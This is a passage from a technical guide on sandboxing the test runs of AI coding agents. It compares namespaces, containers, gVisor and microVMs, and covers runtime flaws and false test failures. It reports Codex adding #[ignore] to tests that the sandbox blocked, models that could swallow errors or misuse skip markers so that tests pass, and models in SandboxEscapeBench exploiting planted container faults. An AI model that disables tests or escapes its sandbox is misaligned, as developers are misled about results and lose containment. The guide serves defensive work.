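The profile blocks the whole disk, then allows the project's virtual environment and a basic set of system paths that Codex maintains. The `extends` line keeps the workspace writable and `.codex` protected. The last rule makes `.env` files unreadable, though on Linux and Windows only down to the depth set above. Codex ignores the profile if an older `sandbox_mode` setting appears anywhere in the loaded configuration, so it is worth checking that the profile has taken effect.

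Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting blocks reads outside the working directories, and users can also list individual credential files to block. If a command needs a secret, Claude Code can give the command a placeholder and have the outside proxy insert the real value, as the credential proxies described earlier do.

Another objection is that the sandbox doesn't cover every part of an agent. Claude Code's file and web tools follow the permission rules instead, so blocking a file for sandboxed commands doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. Hooks (commands that the harness runs at fixed points) and local MCP servers (which connect the agent to other tools and data) run with the user's full access. In Codex, MCP servers and browser tools also have their own controls.

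This matters less for the test run itself, because pytest is a shell command, so it and everything it starts stay inside the sandbox. The risk is that a tool running outside the sandbox acts on a file or a line of text that a test leaves behind. Confining the whole harness removes much of that risk. Pi's documentation describes this as usually the strongest practical option, and warns that confining only the built-in tools leaves Pi itself and its other extensions outside. However, the harness needs its model key, so a single sandbox around everything puts the key in with the test code. A careful design puts the harness in an outer sandbox and runs each test in a stricter one inside it.

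### Mistaking a partial sandbox for a boundary

Pi has no built-in sandbox because its developers think people would mistake a partial one for a security boundary. In the documentation, they describe watching the transcript, reviewing changes and declining to trust a project as useful, but not as security boundaries. They recommend using restrictions from the operating system or a virtual machine, and giving Pi access to as few files, credentials and network services as the task allows.

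A user who sees the word "sandbox" in a menu may not know that reading is unrestricted, that the web tool has separate rules, or that a missing package turns the protection off. Anthropic says its sandbox isn't a complete isolation boundary. Every process sandbox shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat it.

But the objection is much stronger against checks inside the harness than against limits that the kernel enforces. The kernel blocks test code from writing to a read-only mount whether or not the developer understands mounts. Without a built-in sandbox, many users would also run with no confinement at all, because they never get around to setting up a well-built container. On balance, it is better for a harness to include a sandbox, turn it on by default and refuse to run commands when it can't start. Pi's approach suits people who already have an isolated machine and would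 only be slowed down by another layer.

Misunderstandings are also easy to test for. Before running the following script, the developer creates a harmless file, `/home/dev/read-probe`, outside the sandbox. The harness then starts the script through the same function that starts pytest:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import socket

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
        print(name, "allowed")
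    except OSError as error:
        print(name, "blocked:", error)

home = Path("/home/dev")
attempt("read home", lambda: (home / "read-probe").read_text())
attempt("write home", lambda: (home / "write-probe").touch())
attempt("connect", lambda: socket.create_connection(("example.com", 443), 3).close())
```

Under Codex's defaults, the script should print "allowed" on the first line and "blocked" on the other two. Under the bubblewrap command above, it can't read the probe or connect, and it can't write because the new `/home` has no `dev` folder. If the result isn't what the team expects, the sandbox isn't running or its policy is wrong. A failed connection can also mean that the machine is offline, so the developer should run the script once outside the sandbox for comparison. The developer should then delete the probe files.

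## Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Containers, gVisor and virtual machines can all run the parser test with its own file system and no network. They differ mainly in which kernel handles the test's system calls, and so in how much damage a kernel flaw can do.

### One system call under three kernels

When `test_parser.py` runs in a container and opens a sample price list, the request goes directly to the host's kernel. The kernel looks up the path in the container's own view of the file system, but it also serves every other process on the machine, so a flaw in its file-opening code exposes all of them.

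gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a substitute kernel in between. The substitute is an ordinary program that intercepts the test's system calls and carries them out itself, making a narrower range of requests to the host's kernel. Because it has to reimplement Linux, a test that depends on an unusual feature may fail.

In a virtual machine, the guest's own kernel opens the file. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and the guest needs the host mostly for virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. Hostile code that takes over the guest's kernel still needs a second flaw to reach the host, either in the software that provides those devices or in the host's support for virtualization. Amazon's Firecracker creates microVMs, which have few virtual devices and start quickly. Kata Containers runs each container inside a light virtual machine and,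 according to the OpenInfra Foundation's magazine Superuser, still works with Kubernetes and the standard container tools. Microsoft's Azure offers Kata as a feature called Pod Sandboxing, but users have to install gVisor themselves, according to the tutorial site Adam the Automator.

Operators can also combine these layers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. A single unit of about 160 servers starts some three million sandboxes a day. The platform runs containers inside virtual machines, so code that escapes a container reaches the virtual machine's kernel, not the server's. Containers in the same virtual machine still share a kernel.

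### What a container adds to namespaces

A container uses the same namespaces as bubblewrap, but it also brings its own files and limits. Here is the parser test in Docker:

```python
IMAGE = "registry.example.com/parser-tests@sha256:..."

command = [
    "/usr/bin/docker", "run", "--rm", "--name", "parser-run-42",
    "--network", "none",
    "--user", "1000:1000", "--cap-drop", "ALL",
    "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
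    "--memory", "2g", "--cpus", "2", "--pids-limit", "256",
    "--mount", "type=bind,src=/srv/runs/parser-42,dst=/work",
    "--workdir", "/work",
    IMAGE, "pytest", "tests/test_parser.py", "-q",
]
```

The image is a packaged file system with Python, pytest and the system libraries the project needs. The long number after `sha256:` identifies its exact contents, so every run uses the same versions, even if a malicious new release of a dependency comes out between runs. Old vulnerabilities also stay in the image until someone rebuilds it.

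Anything the test writes outside `/work` goes into a temporary layer, which Docker deletes after the run because of `--rm`. The folder mounted at `/work` is a fresh copy of the repository, so a test that deletes everything in it doesn't affect the developer's uncommitted work.

A kernel feature called control groups limits memory, processor time and the number of processes, which keeps a runaway test from halting the machine. A harness can also combine control groups with bubblewrap. These limits don't apply outside the container. On DeepSeek's platform, one agent started a program that printed endlessly, and the service that records output stored tens of gigabytes of it. The harness therefore has to cap the output itself.

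Docker doesn't copy the harness's environment into the container, so tests run in a scrubbed environment by default. Pytest receives the variables that the image defines, a few that Docker sets, and any that the command passes with `--env`.

If `subprocess.run` reaches its time limit, Python kills the `docker` command, but the container keeps running because the Docker service manages it. The harness should then stop the container by name, which is why the example sets a name.

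On a machine with gVisor installed, a team can run the same test on gVisor's kernel by adding `"--runtime", "runsc"` before the image name. The rest of the command stays the same, so the team can start with containers and change the kernel later.

### Disk space and preparation time

Images are large, and a run reads only a small part of them. In Huang and colleagues' sample, the images for Python tasks took up 6.0 GB, of which a run read 6.0%, or about 360 MB. Java images were the largest at 12.1 GB, and runs read 9.2% of them.

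*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox for training agents without container images. It gives each task a mount namespace and a private root folder, then unpacks the repository and a Python virtual environment of about 100 MB into that folder. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, the stored environments took 89 GB, compared with 605 GB for container images.

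They also measured how long a task's environment took to prepare during training, when many tasks start at once:

| Tasks in parallel | Machines | Docker | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 s | 11 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87 s | 20 s |
| 256 | 1 | 124 s | 116 s |
| 256 | 2 | 114 s | 21 s |

The advantage nearly disappeared with 256 tasks on one machine, which overloaded the disk and processor. The rest of the work slowed down too, and a complete attempt at a task took 551 seconds on average, compared with 431 with Docker.

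Much of the gap in the other rows comes from moving files. Unpacking and copying took nearly half of SWE-MiniSandbox's preparation time, and loading images differently can remove much of Docker's delay. Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers across ten machines. The job took over an hour when the system downloaded complete images first, and about 35 minutes when it fetched each part of an image only as a task read it. That was as fast as having every image already on the local disk. In another test, a job took 79 minutes when each sandbox unpacked an archive, as SWE-MiniSandbox does, and 45 minutes when ready-made layers were mounted instead. A developer who reruns one test from an image already on disk avoids most of these delays.

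The lighter sandbox also reproduces environments less faithfully and offers less protection. Yuan and colleagues couldn't get the environments of nine tasks to work properly and counted those tasks as passed in their evaluation. They consider the sandbox less suitable for untrusted or malicious code than containers or virtual machines. The trade-off is reasonable for training on known repositories but not for testing strangers' pull requests, where protection matters most.

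### Memory and small system calls

The main overhead of virtual machines is memory. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. Each microVM has its own kernel and may keep its own copy of files that the host has already loaded. Sharing those copies cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test with a real training workload. Processor time is rarely the constraint, since about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use on average no more than 5% of the processor time they request while they wait for the model. The memory overhead matters little on a laptop that runs one microVM at a time.

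gVisor's main cost is the extra work on each system call. A parser that spends its time calculating barely notices. Test runners, however, make many small calls, because pytest searches folders and Python checks several locations for each module it imports. If interception added two microseconds to a call, a run with a million calls would take two seconds longer. The real delay varies with the type of call and the way gVisor intercepts it, so a team should time its own suite under both runtimes before choosing. Virtual machines handle most system calls inside the guest and avoid this cost, though access to the disk and network can still be slower.

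Rashidi found that researchers have almost never compared isolation designs and permission systems on a shared benchmark. The figures here also come from different machines and workloads, so they don't support a general ranking by speed.

### Checkpoints and rollback

An agent may need to try three repairs from the same starting point, or undo a test run that damaged its files. Copying the repository is enough for the parser, because pytest starts afresh each time. But if the tests depend on a running database or a program that takes minutes to load, the sandbox has to save files and running processes together.

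Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, built a sandbox for this on top of a Firecracker microVM. They noticed that one step of an agent's work changes very little: on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes:

1. It freezes the layer that holds the latest file changes and puts a new, empty layer on top.
2. It makes a frozen copy of the running process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes it.
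3. It writes a second copy of the process to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the first to save memory.
4. To roll back, it switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

Dong and colleagues measured the following times on SWE-bench tasks, with an agent that explored several repairs and returned to earlier states. E2B and CubeSandbox are sandbox systems based on virtual machines.

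| System | Save a checkpoint | Roll back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox saves state while the model is generating its next action, so the agent doesn't wait for it. Saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39% to 51% with the other systems tested. The difference matters for an agent that backtracks constantly, but a half-second delay is negligible for one that rolls back twice an hour.

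Rollback also limits the damage a test can do to the project folder, which a sandbox has to leave writable. It can't undo a message already sent to another server, so it complements limits on network access.

### How containers lose their protection

People often weaken a container for convenience, most commonly by passing a secret with `--env`. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a post by the company's AI Red Team (staff who attack its own AI systems to find weaknesses), notes that this is conventional advice and is reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in the container. An agent's test run also executes code that isn't the operator's.

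Mounting the developer's home directory is worse, because it brings in the SSH keys, cloud logins and saved passwords that the image left out. If the mount is writable, a test can also change shell startup files, which run the next time the developer opens a terminal. NVIDIA advises avoiding folder mounts where possible, and never mounting a writable folder from which something later runs code. The copied repository in the example only partly follows the advice to avoid mounts. The harness should read the test report from it, copy back reviewed source changes, and delete the rest.

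Some projects mount the Docker socket because their tests start containers, but this also gives the tests access to the host. Companies sometimes put an authorization plugin in front of the Docker service, but @IT's *Docker Engine「認可バイパスの危険」が再浮上、過去の“不完全な修正”に起因* (2026) reports that a flaw in Docker Engine before version 29.3.1 let some forbidden requests past plugins that inspect request bodies. Docker advises restricting the service to trusted users, which rules out giving a test access to it. A microVM with its own Docker service, as in Docker Sandboxes, lets such tests start containers without controlling the host's containers.

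The `--privileged` flag removes most of a container's remaining limits and gives it access to the host's devices. People tend to turn it on after a permission error and leave it on, although granting the one missing permission is nearly always enough.

A container also gives no protection if the agent's commands run outside it. SWE-agent manages its terminal sessions through a library called SWE-Rex, which, according to Yuan and colleagues, can run them in a container or directly on the local machine. OpenHands can also start its command service as an ordinary process on the host. These local modes are useful for development and on machines that are already disposable. But the model, the prompts and the test results can look identical in both modes, so one changed setting can remove the isolation without anyone noticing. An unattended harness should exit with an error if it is started in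 local mode, and the probe script from the previous section will show which mode is active.

Dong and colleagues mention that SWE-agent and OpenHands instead keep the control program on the host and run only the commands in the sandbox. This keeps the model key away from the tests, and the container needs no network to reach the model. For Claude Code sessions that skip all permission prompts, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, so that file tools and hooks are confined too. The container then needs a connection to the model's servers. The stricter inner sandbox described earlier can keep the tests away from the model key, but in an unprivileged container, Claude Code's inner sandbox works only with a setting that weakens it.

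### Flaws in runtimes and kernels

Even a well-configured container depends on the program that sets it up, which is runc for Docker and many other tools. NVD's *CVE-2024-21626* records a flaw in runc that could give a container access to the host's files. Version 1.1.12 fixed it in January 2024.

Three more high-severity flaws in runc that could allow a full escape became public in November 2025, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fixed them. In June 2026, *CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) announced a fix for a low-severity flaw that a malicious image could use to make minor changes to the host's files. Docker's way of preparing images blocks the attack, but Podman and containerd were exposed. The 1.3 series has all these fixes from version 1.3.6, and the 1.4 series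 from 1.4.3.

CNCF considers the 2025 flaws most dangerous where people can run unchecked images. A coding agent can do this by building an image from a Dockerfile in a stranger's pull request. When testing such a pull request, the harness should use the operator's image and take only source code from the pull request. Running the container as an ordinary user, in a user namespace that doesn't map the host's root account, limits the damage further.

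Updating runc doesn't fix flaws in the host kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a high-severity kernel flaw, patched in July 2026, that an AI system found in code human reviewers had largely overlooked. The flaw mainly endangers containers with extra network privileges. The article also quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary. That count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers list almost any bug that might affect security as a vulnerability, and few of these bugs let ordinary code escape a container. But AI tools now find kernel flaws quickly, and Cybernews reports that major distributions are slow to deliver the fixes. Attackers therefore have more time to use a known flaw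 than they had when discoveries were rarer.

The agent may itself find a weakness in the sandbox. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, in which capable models found and exploited faults planted in their containers. This result is better evidence about misconfigured containers than about sound ones.

A shared kernel can also crash without an attack. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent that searched all files from the root folder triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops everyone's tests on a server with a shared kernel, but only one task's tests if each task has its own kernel.

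Even with a separate kernel, anything the host and guest share remains a weak point. In September 2026, Docker fixed two flaws in Docker Sandboxes that let a malicious guest reach beyond the shared project folder, as Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports. For users who couldn't update, Docker recommended working on a cloned copy and adding no writable host folders. Version 0.42.0 fixed both flaws, but the next version introduced the key-handling flaw described earlier, so users now need 0.55.0 or newer.

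### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three of these measures as mandatory and another six as recommended. The three are mandatory because, in the AI Red Team's experience, they stop the most serious attacks that start from prompt injection.

| Control | Level | In the parser project |
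|---|---|---|
| Allow network access only to known-good destinations | Mandatory | The test has no network |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Only the copied repository is writable |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | The agent's settings and Git hooks are read-only |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | The container sees no other host folder |
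| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | The harness runs in an outer sandbox |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | The test runs in a microVM |
| Ask a person about every exception, every time | Recommended | No saved approval lets a test use the network |
| Supply secrets only for the task that needs them | Recommended | A proxy holds the price-feed key |
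| Limit how long a sandbox lives | Recommended | Every run gets a new container |

NVIDIA wants no option to approve an agent's changes to configuration files, leaving users to edit them by hand. Its rule against saved approvals covers actions that break the isolation rules. Ordinary commands inside the sandbox don't need a prompt, so the rule needn't bring back approval fatigue.

NVIDIA's team prefers a separate kernel because coding agents run arbitrary code by design, and hostile code can attack a shared kernel directly. It ranks gVisor above a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualization. The team also argues that a virtual machine's overhead is often small compared with the time a model takes to respond. Dong and colleagues' measurements support this for a single developer, since E2B restored a virtual machine in under half a second. The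 argument is weaker for a training run, which starts thousands of sandboxes and needs memory for each one.

A developer can meet all three mandatory controls with bubblewrap or Seatbelt, without a virtual machine, and this seems the right minimum for everyday work. But secret handling should probably rank higher. In its later post, NVIDIA reports that testers could often extract credentials through an agent's chat replies even when network rules blocked a direct transfer, so it tells operators never to give an agent access to persistent secrets. Credentials can leak through test output in a similar way.

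### The parser test under seven arrangements

The table compares what a hostile version of `parser.py` could reach. The last four rows assume a scrubbed environment, no network, no host access beyond a copy of the project, and current software. The namespace sandbox is the bubblewrap command from the previous section, run on that copy. Start-up times assume any image is already on disk.

| Arrangement | What a hostile test could still reach | Start-up cost | Set-up effort | Main use |
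|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell string | Everything the developer can: files, keys, network, all ten variables | A few milliseconds for the shell | None | Exploration on a disposable machine |
| Argument list with allowlist | The same | Almost none | Low: a few rules | Fewer prompts, quoting errors and accidental commands |
| The same with a scrubbed environment | The same, except secrets stored only in variables | Almost none | Low: a short list of variables | Trusted code whose output goes into logs |
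| Namespace sandbox | The project copy, host files left readable, the host's kernel | Milliseconds | Medium: finding the paths that tests need | Daily work on a developer's machine |
| Container | The project copy, the image's files, the host's kernel | From a fraction of a second to seconds | Medium: building and updating an image | Repeatable tests and projects with many dependencies |
| gVisor | The project copy, the image's files, gVisor's kernel | Close to a container's, then slower system calls | Medium to high: a container plus compatibility tests | Strangers' code where virtual machines are impractical |
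| MicroVM | The project copy, the guest's files and kernel | About 0.1 to 0.7 seconds from a saved snapshot | High unless a product or cloud service manages it | Strangers' code on shared or valuable machines |

The measures in the first three rows give nearly the same protection against hostile code, because in each case pytest runs that code with the developer's permissions. They are enough when the main danger is a mistake in a command, the code comes from people the developer trusts, and the machine can't reach anything irreplaceable. They are also enough on a disposable virtual machine that holds no secrets and has no access to other systems, because the virtual machine already isolates the code.

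The largest gain comes in the fourth row, where the test loses access to the network and most of the developer's files. This adds milliseconds of delay and takes perhaps an afternoon to set up. An agent that edits and tests code on a laptop every day should have at least this level of isolation, even in a project with no outside contributors, since one bad dependency or careless clean-up routine can cause harm.

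A container and a strict namespace sandbox both rely on the host's kernel, so a container doesn't necessarily confine a test better. The usual reason to choose a container is its image, which hides the host's files by default and gives every developer and build server the same software versions. If the project already has a well-maintained image, using a container may take less work than listing the paths a test can read.

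The choice between a shared and a separate kernel depends on what else uses the host. If a server tests strangers' pull requests next to other customers' code, a separate kernel is worth the extra half second per run, because one flaw in a shared kernel could expose every customer. A separate kernel is also worth the delay on a build server that holds signing keys, and for long unattended runs that give a capable agent many hours to try to escape. gVisor is a sensible second choice where the cloud provider doesn't allow virtual machines inside its own, provided the test suite works on it.

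These rankings hold only under the table's assumptions. A hostile test could copy the developer's SSH keys from a microVM that has the home directory mounted and open network access, but not from a plain bubblewrap sandbox that hides the home directory. A team with only an afternoon should therefore remove the secrets and network access before changing the kernel.

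## When restrictions make correct tests fail

Every measure described so far can make a test fail even though the code is correct. In such a false failure, the restriction causes the error, and the same code passes once the restriction is gone. Each kind of measure could cause one in the parser project:

| Measure | What happens | What the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed environment | Python can't find a helper module, because the harness removed PYTHONPATH | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
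| No network | The price-feed test can't look up `feed.example.com` | `Temporary failure in name resolution` |
| Limits on writing | A library can't create its cache in `/srv/test-home` | `Read-only file system` |
| Command allowlist | The gate refuses `make samples`, which creates the test data | `FileNotFoundError` |
| Container | A database test tries to start a container of its own | `Cannot connect to the Docker daemon` |

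Two settings recommended earlier cause the failure in the third row. The minimal environment points HOME to `/srv/test-home`, and the bubblewrap command makes that folder read-only. Adding `--tmpfs /srv/test-home` gives the library an empty, writable folder that disappears after the run.

Temporary folders cause similar trouble, and Codex has allowed writes to `/tmp` by default since August 2025, according to *Config* (2025), a version of its settings guide. Write permissions can also fail to take effect. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime applies them only to folders that already exist, so a rule for a cache folder does nothing on a new machine until someone creates the folder.

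Some false failures produce error messages that don't show the cause. Containers usually run on UTC, so a date-parsing test written on a laptop in Tokyo may get the previous day's date. The test then fails with an ordinary assertion error, which looks like a bug in the parser.

Sometimes the restriction should stay and the test setup should change. If the test that empties database tables fails because it can't reach the live database, the sandbox is working as intended, and the test needs a disposable database.

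### How Codex disabled tests it couldn't run

A developer who set up a sandbox will probably recognize "Operation not permitted" as a sandbox error. A model has only the error message and an instruction to make the tests pass, and harnesses such as Aider send it the error again after every failed repair, so it may change correct code. For example, if the sandbox blocks a parser's connection to a price feed, the model might catch the connection error and return an empty list. A test that checks only that the parser returns a list would then pass, but in production the parser would report no prices whenever the feed is down.

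The other easy response is to disable the test. In May 2025, an OpenAI developer using Codex to work on Codex itself noticed that the agent sometimes disabled two tests, `keeps_previous_response_id_between_tasks` and `retries_on_early_close`. Both start a mock web server on a free local port, which the Seatbelt policy for Codex's automatic mode blocks. When the developer ran the tests under this policy, the first one stopped with "Operation not permitted" while starting the server, before it had checked anything.

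Codex responded by adding `#[ignore]`, which makes Rust skip a test unless someone asks for it. Skipping the test was reasonable inside the sandbox, where the port was unavailable. But the annotation is part of the source code, so if the developer had overlooked it, it would have disabled the test for everyone, including on build servers where the port is available.

OpenAI fixed this with the variable `CODEX_SANDBOX_NETWORK_DISABLED`, which Codex sets to 1 for any command without full network access. Each of the two tests now checks for the variable and, if it is set, prints a message and returns early. Both tests still run in full outside the sandbox. When the developer ran `cargo test` under Seatbelt, it failed before the change and succeeded after it, so only "real failures" should now stop the run when Codex tests its own code.

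### A missing token that looks like a bad login

A missing credential is harder to recognize, because the program that needs it usually reports a login failure. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* describes a Codex issue in which tools that needed GITHUB_TOKEN or SENTRY_API_TOKEN failed with an unclear authentication error. Codex's name filter had removed the variables, but the output didn't show this. An agent that trusts such an error may rewrite working login code, or ask the user for a new token that the filter will also remove.

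OpenAI has since turned that filter off by default, but any team that turns it on, or builds a minimal environment, can get the same error. The article suggests switching off the name filter and permitting the needed variable with `include_only`. Its sample configuration won't work, however, because it starts from `core`, which lacks the token. The policy has to start from the full environment:

```toml
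[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = true
include_only = ["PATH", "HOME", "LANG", "GITHUB_TOKEN"]
```

This gives the token to every command the agent runs, including every test, so supplying it only to the command that needs it is safer. The article recommends printing the whole environment to find the missing variable, but the names-only check described earlier is enough.

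The same symptom can also occur when GitHub's command-line tool keeps its login in the macOS keychain and a sandboxed command can't use it, as Aident AI's *Codex Says Your GitHub CLI Token Is Invalid?* explains. The company, which sells an alternative way to connect agents to GitHub, sensibly advises running the same status check and one harmless request in both an ordinary terminal and Codex. If only Codex fails, the token is probably fine, and replacing it won't help.

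### Naming the blocked action

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what the sandbox forbids, because the kernel returns only a short error code, and a failed name lookup looks the same whether the sandbox has no network or the server is briefly down.

OpenAI ran into this problem in February 2026. *Agent IDE* (2026), a copy of the Codex repository that includes OpenAI's change notes, records a test in which Codex had to build a small Rust program with one dependency. The download failed with "Could not resolve host", and Codex could treat this as a temporary network problem and stop without asking for access. OpenAI changed the model's instructions so that it should request approval after likely sandbox errors. The only effect described in the note is that the new wording makes a request more likely.

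A harness can report the restrictions it applied so that the model doesn't have to infer them. After a failed run, it could add one fixed line to the output: "This command had no network access and could write only to /srv/parser, /tmp, /run and /home." To report individual blocked actions, it needs a record from the sandbox. OpenAI lets Codex users export logs that include the network proxy's allow and deny decisions, which help distinguish a blocked connection from a broken server.

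Clear messages about sandbox restrictions weaken protection only slightly, since hostile code can discover the limits by trying them. However, the model may use these messages to attribute a real bug to the sandbox, or to request more access than the test needs. It should treat a message as a reason to investigate whether the sandbox caused the failure.

### Marker variables

In the parser project, a marker variable could work like this:

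```python
import os
import pytest

needs_network = pytest.mark.skipif(
    os.environ.get("PARSER_NETWORK") == "off",
    reason="the sandbox has no network",
)

@needs_network
def test_live_feed():
    ...
```

The harness sets `PARSER_NETWORK` when it starts pytest, and pytest then counts the test as skipped. Codex's early return is harder to notice, because Rust counts a test that returns normally as passed and by default hides what it printed, so the report looks as if the test had checked something.

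A test suite can also accumulate many skipped tests. *make tests pass cleanly in sandbox*, a later change to Codex, modifies 19 files containing more than 30 tests that are skipped without a network and five more that are skipped under Seatbelt. The change added at least 14 of the checks that cause these skips. The affected tests cover central features such as resuming a session and summarizing a long conversation, so a successful run in the sandbox is weak evidence that those features work. Someone has to run these tests elsewhere before the merge.

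An agent could also misuse the marker to skip a test it finds difficult. *AGENTS.md* (Bolin, 2025), the instruction file Codex reads when working on its own code, prohibits adding or modifying any code related to the network marker. The rule also covers a second marker, `CODEX_SANDBOX`, which lets tests that start Seatbelt detect that they are already running inside it and can't start it again. Nothing enforces these instructions, but a harness can search the diff for the variables' names and hold any change that contains them.

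The marker must match the real restriction too. According to *Agent IDE* (2026), OpenAI added a test in March 2026 to check that a command the user runs directly doesn't inherit the network marker from the agent's current turn. A stale marker would make tests skip themselves even when the network works. Markers are also best kept out of the program's own code. OpenAI's change to 19 files makes Codex's web client ignore proxy settings under Seatbelt, so tests there use a slightly different client from the one users get.

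### Installing with a network, testing without one

Many network failures happen before any test starts, because a package is missing. A harness can avoid them by splitting the run into two phases. For the parser project, it would:

1. Install the exact package versions in an approved lock file into `/srv/venvs/parser`, with access to the package registry.
2. Remove the network access and any registry token, and make the virtual environment read-only.
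3. Run pytest offline, as often as the agent wants.

Codex cloud's setup phase, described earlier, follows the same pattern. The main drawback is inflexibility. If the agent adds a dependency, someone has to check the new package, and then the harness has to repeat the first phase.

The first phase also has to behave the same way in every run. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a set-up script that downloaded private Go packages when tested on its own. When the user started a task, the variable with the GitHub token was empty and the download failed. This is one report, but it shows why a team should test set-up by starting a real task.

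### Local stand-ins

A fake price feed or an empty PostgreSQL server removes the need for an outside connection, but the sandbox still has to let the test reach that feed or server. In the Codex case, the sandbox blocked the mock server.

On Linux, a network namespace solves this with its own private `localhost`. Codex's optional network proxy blocks local addresses by default, but a user can permit `localhost` or one exact address without opening the rest of the private network. Doing so still exposes other services on the permitted address.

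A test can also replace the download function, inside the Python process, with one that returns a saved response. This needs no port, so it works under the strictest rules. But it is less realistic, because the test no longer covers the code that sends the request, handles timeouts and reads the reply. That matters little for the parser's tests, but it would defeat the purpose of testing retries after a dropped connection.

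### An exception for one command

Some tests need the real system, and then the agent can ask to run one command outside the sandbox. The request should name the test, the blocked action and the reason:

> Run `pytest tests/test_feed.py -q` outside the sandbox. It failed because the sandbox has no network, and it must connect to feed.example.com.

The user should read the diff before approving any run outside the sandbox, and the approval should apply only once. Opening the network for one command while keeping the file limits is better than leaving the sandbox entirely, if the harness supports it.

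This remedy gives up containment for one run and needs someone to be present. It also relies on that person paying attention, and frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue. A test that needs an exception every day should get a stand-in or a permanent, narrow rule.

Switching the sandbox off for the whole session is the worst choice because it gives up the most protection. A test that needs only one port gets access to every file and server the developer can reach, and so does every later command, including tests of code the agent hasn't written yet. According to OpenAI, full access in Codex also changes the default for web search from stored results to live pages. The model therefore reads more untrusted text while its commands are unrestricted. Because the tests now pass, nobody finds out which permission they needed, so the setting tends to stay.

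A different problem can occur when Codex runs inside Docker and its sandbox fails to start because the container blocks features the sandbox uses. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and turning off Codex's sandbox. Commands remain confined as long as the container holds no secrets and has its own network limits.

### Finding the cause in the parser project

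The most useful check is to run the unchanged code under the same restrictions, ideally before the agent edits anything. For the parser project, the procedure is as follows:

1. The harness copies the last trusted commit to a new folder and mounts it at `/srv/parser` inside the sandbox. It runs the suite with the same launch function, environment and time limit that it will use for the agent, and saves the list of failed tests with their error messages.
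2. For each failure, it repeats that one test with one restriction lifted, starting with the one that the error message suggests. If the test passes, the restriction caused the failure. DATABASE_URL must point to a disposable database throughout, or lifting the network limit could let a test empty the live one.
3. Someone chooses a remedy for each false failure, and the harness repeats step 1.
4. After the agent's edit, the harness runs the changed code under the same restrictions and compares the two lists.

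Suppose `test_live_feed` and `test_cache` fail in step 1, and the same two plus `test_number` fail in step 4. The agent should look only at `test_number`. The comparison gives these results for a single test:

| Unchanged code, restricted | Unchanged code, restriction lifted | Changed code, restricted | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Not needed | Fails | The agent's change |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The restriction |
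| Fails | Fails | Fails | An older bug, a missing service or a second restriction |

The first row has an exception when the agent's change makes the parser write a cache file, because correct new code can then fail where the old code passed. The error message usually shows this, and running the changed code in a disposable container with the cache file's folder writable will confirm it. A test that fails at random can also make the comparison misleading, so surprising results are worth repeating a few times. New tests have no earlier result, so the agent has to rely on the error message and the stated restrictions.

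Users can run a single test under Codex's sandbox with `codex sandbox linux` or `codex sandbox macos`, followed by the test command. On macOS, the `--log-denials` option records what the sandbox blocked. The harness should repeat the baseline whenever someone changes the sandbox policy, the container image or the harness version, because failures caused by a stricter default would otherwise look like new bugs.
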